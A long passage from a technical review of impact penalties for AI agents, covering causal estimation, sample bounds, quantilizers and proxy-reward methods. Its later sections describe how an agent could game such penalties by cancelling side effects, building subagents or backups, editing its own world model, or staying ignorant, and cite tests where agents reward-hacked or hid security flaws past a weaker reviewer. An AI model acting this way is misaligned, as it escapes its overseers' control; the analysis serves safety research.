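Other analysts have estimated the size of the effect differently. *Synthetic Control* (2026) uses a new way of finding the weights and reproduces the original estimate almost exactly. *An alternative to synthetic control for models with many covariates under sparsity* (2020) finds a larger effect. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017), which first removes noise from the donors' data, suggests that the original estimate was too large.

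All of these estimates assume that the law did not affect the donor states. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that Californians may have bought cigarettes across the border, in states such as Nevada. If that raised Nevada's sales by 10 packs per person, it raised synthetic California's by 2.3, and the estimated effect is 2.3 packs too large. If a donor state adopts measures like California's, the estimated effect is too small. Abadie and colleagues left out 12 states for such reasons and ended their analysis in 2000 because many of the remaining states had adopted similar measures by then.

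Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, use the series' own past as well as the donors. A simple version for the river is

yₜ = μₜ + βxₜ + εₜ, with μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ.

Here y is the valley's level, x is that of a river without a program, β is the strength of their relationship, μ is a background level that drifts slowly, and ε and η are noise. The method fits the model to data from before the program to find plausible values for β, μ and the amounts of noise. For each plausible combination, it simulates the valley's river after the starting date as if there were no program, then subtracts the simulated levels from the measured ones. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval for the effect.

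Such intervals widen with time because the background level drifts. If the standard deviations of η and ε are 0.05 and 0.10 metres, the interval is about ±0.22 metres after one month and ±0.52 metres after two years, even when the analyst knows β and the starting level exactly, so an effect of 0.2 metres would be hard to detect in any single month.

Both methods fail for a system that affects everything. Suppose the program lowers its own river by 0.20 metres and the two donor rivers by 0.15 each. The weighted average of the donors also falls by 0.15, so the estimated effect is only 0.05. If all three rivers fall by 0.20, the estimate is zero. A good donor must share the valley's influences but be unaffected by the program. The further a system reaches, the fewer such donors remain, until the only unaffected things left are too unrelated to help predict river levels. The analyst can still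 extrapolate from the past, but has no unaffected comparison to check whether something else changed at the same time.

### Estimating whole distributions

The estimates so far are of averages or single probabilities. Computing the distances discussed earlier requires entire distributions for both worlds, and records from everyday use are also subject to confounding.

Krikamol Muandet and colleagues developed counterfactual mean embeddings for this purpose in 2021. An embedding represents a distribution of outcomes by their average similarity to each possible outcome, as scored by a kernel. The maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between two embeddings. The method uses untreated cases to estimate how outcomes depend on background variables such as the weather, then averages over the treated cases' weather to estimate the embedding for a world without the intervention. In the valley's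 records, a raw comparison with the same-state kernel gives a discrepancy of 0.40. Adjusting for the weather and averaging over all months gives the correct value of 0.14.

Edward Kennedy, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Larry Wasserman instead estimate the density, the smooth curve that shows how likely each value of an outcome is. They approximate it with a curve from a simpler family. They also estimate the distance between the two worlds' densities and propose it as a measure of effect. In their example, they compare the immune cell counts of HIV patients under two treatments. The results suggested that combination therapy had helped high-risk patients most, which a difference in averages would not have shown.

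Their estimators use double robustness, which gives an analyst two chances to be right. One can estimate the effect of the program by predicting outcomes from the weather, or by reweighting months according to how likely the program was to run in them. A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For the chance of a low river with the program on, it averages

m(x) + (A/e(x)) × (Y − m(x))

over all months. Here x is the weather, m(x) the predicted chance with the program on, and e(x) the probability that the program runs in that weather. A and Y are 1 if the program ran and if the river was low, and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the predictions by the errors they made in months when the program did run.

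The true answer is 0.30. The table shows the result when the analyst gets either part wrong.

| Predictions m(x) | e(x) correct (0.8 dry, 0.2 wet) | e(x) wrong (0.5 always) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.45 dry, 0.15 wet) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (0.39 always) | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The estimate fails only if two mistakes occur together. In a randomised experiment the analyst knows e(x), the probability of treatment, because the design sets it. Sawarni and colleagues use this kind of correction in their main estimates, so a poor model of an agent's behaviour makes the result less precise but does not bias it. No version of the correction protects against bias from an unrecorded common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

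Recent work combines the two approaches. In 2023, Diego Martinez-Taboada, Aaditya Ramdas and Kennedy published a doubly robust test for differences between embeddings that is quick to compute. In 2025, Houssam Zenati and colleagues extended the idea from single treatments to policies, which is closer to what the designer of an agent would need.

### The price of detail

Even with perfect experiments, a detailed description of the world needs an enormous number of runs. Suppose there are k cells and an auditor wants to know whether two worlds have the same distribution or lie at least ε apart in total variation. Siu-On Chan, Ilias Diakonikolas, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2014 that the number of samples required is, up to a constant factor,

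max( k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε² ).

With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are 2³⁰ cells, or about a billion. At ε = 0.1, the first term is 2²⁰/0.046, or about 23 million runs. With 60 variables, the first term is about 2 × 10¹³ runs, which would take most of a year at a million runs a second.

An impact penalty has to estimate the distance between the outcome distributions with and without the intervention, not just detect whether they differ. Jiantao Jiao, Yanjun Han and Tsachy Weissman showed that estimating this distance to within ε requires on the order of k/(ε² ln k) samples, where k is the number of possible outcomes. For 30 binary variables and ε = 0.1, that is about five billion samples.

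These figures apply when any pattern among the variables is possible. Assumptions about structure reduce them drastically. If each variable in a causal diagram depends directly on at most two others, 120 probabilities describe each world instead of a billion. If the variables are all independent, a few hundred runs are enough to test for a difference, again up to a constant factor. But an analyst who assumes the wrong structure can miss the change the program made.

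Another option is to estimate only the change in each variable's own probability. Suppose an auditor wants these estimates to be within 0.10 for every variable at once, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 1,600 runs in each world are enough for 30 variables, and about 5,000 for a billion, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of questions are therefore feasible if the penalty treats them one at a time, but not if it compares every combination of answers. Treating them one at a time would still miss a change in how often the two village wells run dry together.

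The sampling error of the maximum mean discrepancy shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, regardless of the number of variables. But this error can still hide a real difference if the kernel is only weakly sensitive to that difference.

### Forecasts made before acting

An impact penalty has to be computed before the agent acts, when the most important data don't exist yet. If nobody has ever opened all the gates at once, no log contains the result, and reweighting can't help because the propensity score e(x) is zero. The agent can then estimate the impact only from its model of the valley.

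Running the model more times doesn't make it more accurate. Suppose the model underestimates how much water the gates release, so it puts the chance of a low river with the program on at 0.22 when the true chance is 0.30. A million simulated months for each world give an effect of 0.02 with a 95% interval of about ±0.001. The true effect of 0.10 is far outside that interval. The interval accounts for random error in the simulation but not for error in the model, which is often larger.

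Designers can test part of the model in advance. They can have the agent forecast periods in which it does nothing and compare the forecasts with what happens, as in a placebo test. They can also try small, reversible actions and check the predicted effects. Both tests are useful for actions that resemble the ones tested, but they provide little evidence about the first large action of a new kind, which is when designers need the penalty most.

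Acting does not reveal the true impact either, because only one of the two worlds happens. An agent could therefore be wrong about its impact for a long time, even if it has no incentive to distort the estimate.

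## What happens when an agent minimises the measure

Penalising impact affects which plan an agent carries out, whereas an auditor's measurement does not. An agent that maximises U = u − μR favours plans with a low R. Some of these plans change very little, but others change a great deal in ways that R misses, and a more thorough search finds more of them. A measure can therefore be accurate for almost every plan an auditor is likely to examine and still be badly wrong about the plan the agent chooses.

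### Cancelling side effects

Yudkowsky's first objection under *The mathematics of reduced impact* was that an agent could lower a coarse-grained penalty by acting on an enormous scale. It would use nanotechnology to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the agent. He wrote that a huge penalty over the whole world is "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power". In his smaller example, the agent's answer to a question leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the agent goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

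*Low impact*, an article about AI alignment on the reference website Arbital, gives more examples. One agent cures cancer and then keeps the number of deaths worldwide each year at its old level. Another edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if the agent had done nothing. A third sets up a weather-control system so that the agent's later actions no longer disturb the weather.

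Christiano replied that the agent can always do nothing. The ceiling on the task score therefore limits how much impact the agent will accept, so it will reject the nanotechnology scheme as long as the scheme itself reliably incurs a penalty above that limit.

This reply assumes that inaction incurs no penalty. Suppose the baseline is a world in which the agent never started, and the agent's presence alone gives R = 2. At μ = 100, doing nothing scores −200. A cancelling operation that does nothing except lower R to 0.5 scores −50, so the agent prefers it. Arbital mentions a proposed penalty that is a fraction whose denominator could approach zero in some imaginable worlds. An agent with that penalty would spend all its effort further reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

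The reply also assumes that the measure registers the cancelling operation, which is harder to ensure because a successful cancellation restores the recorded variables by definition. Suppose a cure earns 1,000 points and has R = 2, for a total of 800. If the agent also cancels the cure's side effects, R falls to 0.2 and the total rises to 980. Both plans score higher than inaction, so neither the ceiling on the task score nor the option of doing nothing stops the agent from cancelling. The measure would stop it only by including a variable that the cancelling operation has to disturb.

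Finally, the measure needs a precise definition of "doing nothing". Yudkowsky pointed out that even an idle computer emits radiation from its circuits and updates its display at particular moments. If every pattern of radiation and display timing counts as the same null action, the agent can choose whichever pattern serves its other goals and incur no penalty. Christiano's proposal to count only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour has a similar gap. He acknowledged that an agent could send out machines that wait an hour before taking over the world, although he thought it would be hard to do this without some predictable effect outside the box.

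### Setting the weight of the penalty

One way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

A plan beats inaction when u − μR is above zero, or equivalently when μ is below u/R. As μ falls, the agent therefore first adopts the plan with the highest task score per unit of measured impact. Here are two plans under two different measures.

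| Plan | Task score | R under a good measure | R under a poor measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disastrous | 1,000 | 50 | 0.55 |

Under the good measure, the modest plan beats inaction when μ is below 1,800, and the disastrous plan beats the modest one only when μ is below about 2, so the agent chooses the modest plan at any value in between. Under the poor measure, the disastrous plan beats inaction when μ is below 1,818 and beats the modest plan when μ is below 2,000, so no value of μ makes the agent choose the modest plan, even though the measure correctly ranks the disaster as the larger impact.

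A measure that counts chaotic effects can fail in the same way, because almost any action then has nearly the maximum impact. With R = 49.5 for the modest plan and 50 for the disaster, the agent again goes straight from idleness to disaster as μ falls. Lindner and colleagues describe this choice between an idle agent and an insufficiently restrained one. They consider the problem most serious when ordinary actions, such as moving around, have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects, little is lost when the penalty blocks them.

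Operators might also lower μ too far without noticing because, as Naiff and Goel point out, the agent may foresee long-term effects that its operators don't. In other cases, there may be no useful action with a low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that news that an AI had done anything at all could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of later AI systems.

### Letting the wanted effects through

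Designers usually know more about the effects they want than about all the effects they want to avoid, so they could exempt the wanted ones. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting a message O that the agent sends. A backup system sends a random message if the agent is off, so that O is possible in both worlds. The penalty then compares only worlds that contain the same message:

R = max over cells of |P(cell | X, O) − P(cell | ¬X, O)|.

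A commenter under the 2012 post similarly suggested comparing the world with one where a trivial program idles for a while and then prints the same answer.

Suppose the agent in the valley may only send farmers advice on irrigation. Both worlds contain the advice, so the effects of following it cancel out. If the agent also opened a gate itself, that would still count towards R, but if it only sends advice that would lead farmers to empty the river, R is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this limitation because they aim here to confine the danger to the message.

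They also describe a narrower exemption. An AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the owners make an announcement, A, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without the AI. The penalty compares only worlds in which A happens, so the world with the AI has to resemble one in which the random pick happened to be the best stock. The AI can make success much more likely, but success should look much as it would have without the AI. This requires A to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI, because otherwise the comparison world is very unusual and resembling it doesn't guarantee safety.

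Exempting every consequence of success would allow too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, people will notice their pink cars, which is fine. But if the paint contains machines that copy themselves, the spread of these machines is also a consequence of painting the cars. One proposal on Arbital is to allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. This rules out the machines, but it gives the wrong answer for shutting down a nuclear plant, where people would want less than the typical release of radioactivity. As a fallback, the agent could use the measure to list a plan's largest effects and ask its operators to judge which are acceptable.

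Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest dividing a desired effect between two agents. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Alice supplies one and Bob the other, but each agent is designed to optimise only for worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so supplying a single coordinate has a low impact. In reality both agents are on, so the laser hits. The scheme breaks down if the agents can observe each other, because each would then have evidence that the other is on.

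### Several systems, and systems that build others

Harmful effects can combine the way Alice's and Bob's coordinates do. 800 programs that each raise the chance of a low river by 0.001 can together raise it from 0.20 to 1, but at μ = 100 each program loses only 0.1 points.

An agent could also hide its impact by building a backup that would take over its task if it stopped. Arbital explains that the measured impact of each would then be almost zero, as with the two programs that could each empty the reservoir alone. A designer could penalise the agent for the later consequences of building the backup. But an agent that minimises its impact over many tasks would still have reason to interfere in other ways, such as by stabilising the weather in advance or influencing its programmers to request less disruptive tasks.

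The more general difficulty, called the subagent problem, affects measures that refer to the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility. Armstrong analysed what happens to these measures when an agent builds another agent. According to Naiff and Goel's summary, he concluded that a rule against losing an ability still works, but a rule against gaining one can fail because the second agent can gain the ability instead.

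Suppose the program in the valley must not gain control over more water. It builds a second program that takes over every gate in the region and ignores the first program's commands. The first program gains no ability to bring about new river levels, so its penalty stays low. This works only if building the second program doesn't incur a large penalty and the first program doesn't control the second once the second starts to act. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions fairly easy to meet, and add that the agent could instead persuade a person to act for it.

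Measures based on the state of the world, such as the twenty billion questions, avoid this problem because they count a change no matter which system causes it. Rules against losing abilities still allow a powerful agent to make large changes that it can reverse, as with the agent that could mend a vase.

### Changing the forecast instead of the plan

The agent uses its own model of the world to calculate R, so it could lower the penalty by changing the model instead of the plan. Suppose a plan earns 1,000 points and the model gives R = 50. At μ = 100, the plan scores −4,000. If the agent edits the model so that it gives R = 0.5, the same plan scores 950.

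Whether the agent has a reason to make the edit depends on which version of its model evaluates the edit. If the agent uses its present model to judge "edit the model, then carry out the plan", R is still 50 and the score is −4,000. If its objective uses whatever number the model produces after the edit, the score is 950. A designer therefore needs the first kind of objective, but it may be hard to tell which kind an agent has. Armstrong and Levinstein note that even changing how the agent processes its inputs might change R. They consider the argument that an agent committed to low impact would keep that commitment when modifying itself, but don't find it fully reassuring.

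In ordinary reward tampering, an agent interferes with the signal that measures its performance. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper is stronger with an impact penalty, because a false model of its impact would also free the agent to pursue its goal in the real world.

An agent can lower its measured impact without editing anything if it avoids learning about the effects of its actions. In the earlier storm example, a program that doesn't know the wind direction measures no impact, while one that checks it before acting measures 0.20, a penalty of 20 points at μ = 100. Using the present model to judge whether to check doesn't help, because that model already predicts the higher penalty. Arbital asks whether a penalty on foreseeable effects would let an agent release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Recording the total number of victims would catch this case, but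 not cases where the total is also uncertain because the agent chose not to investigate.

### What a guarantee would have to bound

To guarantee that a low penalty prevents serious harm, a designer would have to connect the measured impact to what people value. Let v(w) be the value of a detailed world w, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c(w) be its coarse description. Suppose some function g of the coarse description, also between 0 and 1, approximates v to within η:

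|v(w) − g(c(w))| ≤ η for every world w that could occur.

Let P₁ and P₀ be the true distributions of coarse descriptions with and without the agent, and let P̂₁ and P̂₀ be the agent's estimates of them. E₁ and E₀ are expected values in the true worlds with and without the agent. The bound follows in three steps:

- Replacing v with g changes the expected value in each world by at most η, or 2η in total.
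- Because g lies between 0 and 1, its expected value differs between the two worlds by at most TV(P₁, P₀).
- By the triangle inequality, TV(P₁, P₀) is at most the estimated distance plus the error in each estimate.

Together, these give

|E₁v − E₀v| ≤ 2η + TV(P̂₁, P̂₀) + TV(P₁, P̂₁) + TV(P₀, P̂₀).

Suppose η is 0.05, the estimated total variation is 0.02 and each model error is 0.01. The expected value can then change by at most 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.14. The agent's penalty covers only the 0.02, so even if the agent reduced this to zero, the bound would still be 0.12. To limit the change to 0.05, a designer would have to reduce η to 0.005, if the other terms kept their original values.

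The bound requires η to hold in every world the agent could bring about, which is much more demanding than holding on average. In an ordinary year, the number of deaths might be a good guide to how well people's lives are going. But if an agent cures cancer and kills as many people in other ways as cancer would have, the number stays the same while v falls. No historical record would reveal this error, because nothing like it has happened before.

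The same is true of errors in the agent's model. Suppose 10,000 of the agent's possible plans earn the full task score but do great damage, and the model overlooks the damage in 0.1% of them. An auditor who tested 100 of these plans at random would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But ten of the plans get the full score and a penalty near zero, so an agent that searches all 10,000 will choose one of the ten over any safe plan that scores less. Testing a weaker agent doesn't rule this out either, because a more capable one considers plans that the weaker agent never found.

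### Choosing at random among good plans

Another approach is to limit how far the agent's choices differ from those of a trusted source. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

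A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over plans, such as the trades that a human might make. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

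The designer doesn't have to know what the cost is. Suppose the base distribution covers a million equally likely plans, and the ten with the highest scores would in fact be disastrous. A maximiser would certainly choose one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 10,000, so it has a 0.1% chance of choosing a disastrous plan. This is 100 times the chance under the base distribution, which is the most the bound allows.

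The total variation distance between this quantilizer and its base distribution is 1 − q = 0.99, almost the maximum. A designer who limited total variation would therefore reject it. The protection comes from the limit on the ratio between probabilities, which total variation doesn't measure.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects only about as strongly as taking the best of 100 samples, so it would rarely find a plan that the base distribution produces once in a billion attempts. The bound is also useless if the base distribution is dangerous, and it weakens over a series of choices. If the agent quantilizes two successive decisions separately with q = 0.01, a harmful pair of choices can become 10,000 times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over them.

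### From policies to worlds

Limits on an agent's policy can also limit its effect on the world. Suppose the policy affects the world only through the actions it selects. Any description of the outcome is then a function of the full history of states and actions, perhaps with added noise. By the data-processing inequality, an f-divergence between the outcome distributions of two policies is at most the same f-divergence between their history distributions.

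The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two policies' histories is the sum, over all steps, of the expected divergence between their choices of action. Over 100 steps with 0.0002 nats each, the total is 0.02 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between the outcomes to 0.10. With 0.02 nats per step, the total is 2 nats and the limit is 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. A penalty on the average divergence per step can therefore be small even when the outcomes are very different.

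These limits apply to the difference from a world where the base policy is running, not from a world without any agent. If the base policy always does nothing, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite whenever the agent has any chance of doing something else. These methods therefore need a base policy that already does useful work and is acceptably safe.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, developed such a method for agents whose reward only approximates what the designer wants. They call the approximate reward a proxy and assume that it has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. The agent loses points for differences in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. With visit shares m(s, a) for the agent and b(s, a) for the base policy, the chi-squared divergence is

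χ² = Σ (m(s, a) − b(s, a))² / b(s, a).

As long as the agent never visits anything that the base policy never visits, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Each gain is an improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.36, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.875.

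Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars earn points for a proxy, the average speed of all vehicles, while the true goal is to shorten commutes. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the highway clear while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The second environment sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and its proxy ignores the rules' political downsides. The third gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra points for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The last trains a chatbot, using a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

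The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level penalty, KL | Action-level penalty, χ² | State-and-action visits, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
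| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action-level |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one, but the action-level penalties did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tests. The insulin agent gave only slightly less insulin at each step, yet the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising state visits addresses this directly because the state includes blood sugar. For the chatbot, each reply counts as a single step, so the two methods are equivalent.

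The advantage was smallest in traffic, where a version that counted visits to states but ignored actions did much worse, at −2.18. The comparison also uses whichever penalty weight worked best for each method according to the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have in practice.

Visit shares are averages over time, so they can hide brief events. Suppose a chemical spill lasts one step in a run of 1,000, and happens in 10% of runs under the base policy but in every run under the agent's. Its share of visits rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, which adds only about 0.008 to χ², even though the total variation distance between complete histories is at least 0.90.

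The agent also has to estimate the divergence, and it can exploit errors in this estimate too. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that agents trained with the earlier method still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached, where the penalty should have been infinite. The method estimates visit ratios with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies apart, and this network was undertrained. More thorough training greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues found no such visits in the pandemic and insulin tests, but acknowledge that the network may have failed to detect them.

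They also propose training the agent against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Agents trained this way did better than the earlier ones in this worst case. The guarantee still depends on r, which a designer can only estimate, and on how well the base policy covers the situations that matter.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids choosing the penalty's weight in advance. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each possible action and a safe default. The penalty Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores for the action and for the default, as in attainable utility preservation. The agent picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U here is its own score for the action. After each step, the weight λ changes by

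λ ← λ + k(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the observed loss between 0 and 1, α is the target loss rate and k is the step size. The weight therefore rises after a harmful action and slowly falls after harmless ones.

The guarantee assumes that the default never causes a loss, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that the controller observes each loss. With finitely many states and actions, there is then a weight λ̄ above which the agent always picks the default. Losses stop at that point and λ falls, so λ can never exceed λ̄ + k. The total change in λ is k times the difference between the total loss and α per step. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss after n steps is therefore at most

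α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/k + 1)/n.

With α = 0.05, λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and k = 0.3, the limit is 0.16 after 100 steps and about 0.051 after 10,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. The paper also gives weaker bounds for delayed or noisy reports of losses.

The first test used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, a coding agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the patch with the least effort was the default. Half the time, the researchers instructed the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model reviewed each patch in ten separate calls, seeing only four other files from the project in each call.

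| Rule | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates stayed close to or below the targets, but the review scores seem to have contributed little. Using the most thorough patch for a random 9% of the problems, and the default for the rest, would also give a flaw rate of 5%. On these figures, it would solve about 13.5% of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the calibrated method.

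The second test used text adventure games in which the agent can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty, 10.9% with a target of 10% and 6.2% with a target of 5%. The average reward fell from 54.0 without a penalty to 49.0 with the 10% target and 39.5 with the 5% target. The language model that played the game also judged the violations, in separate calls, so control over the violation rate can be no more reliable than that model's judgements.

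The paper acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The controller raises λ only after a loss. In the numerical example above, the guarantee would allow up to 11 full losses even with a target of zero.
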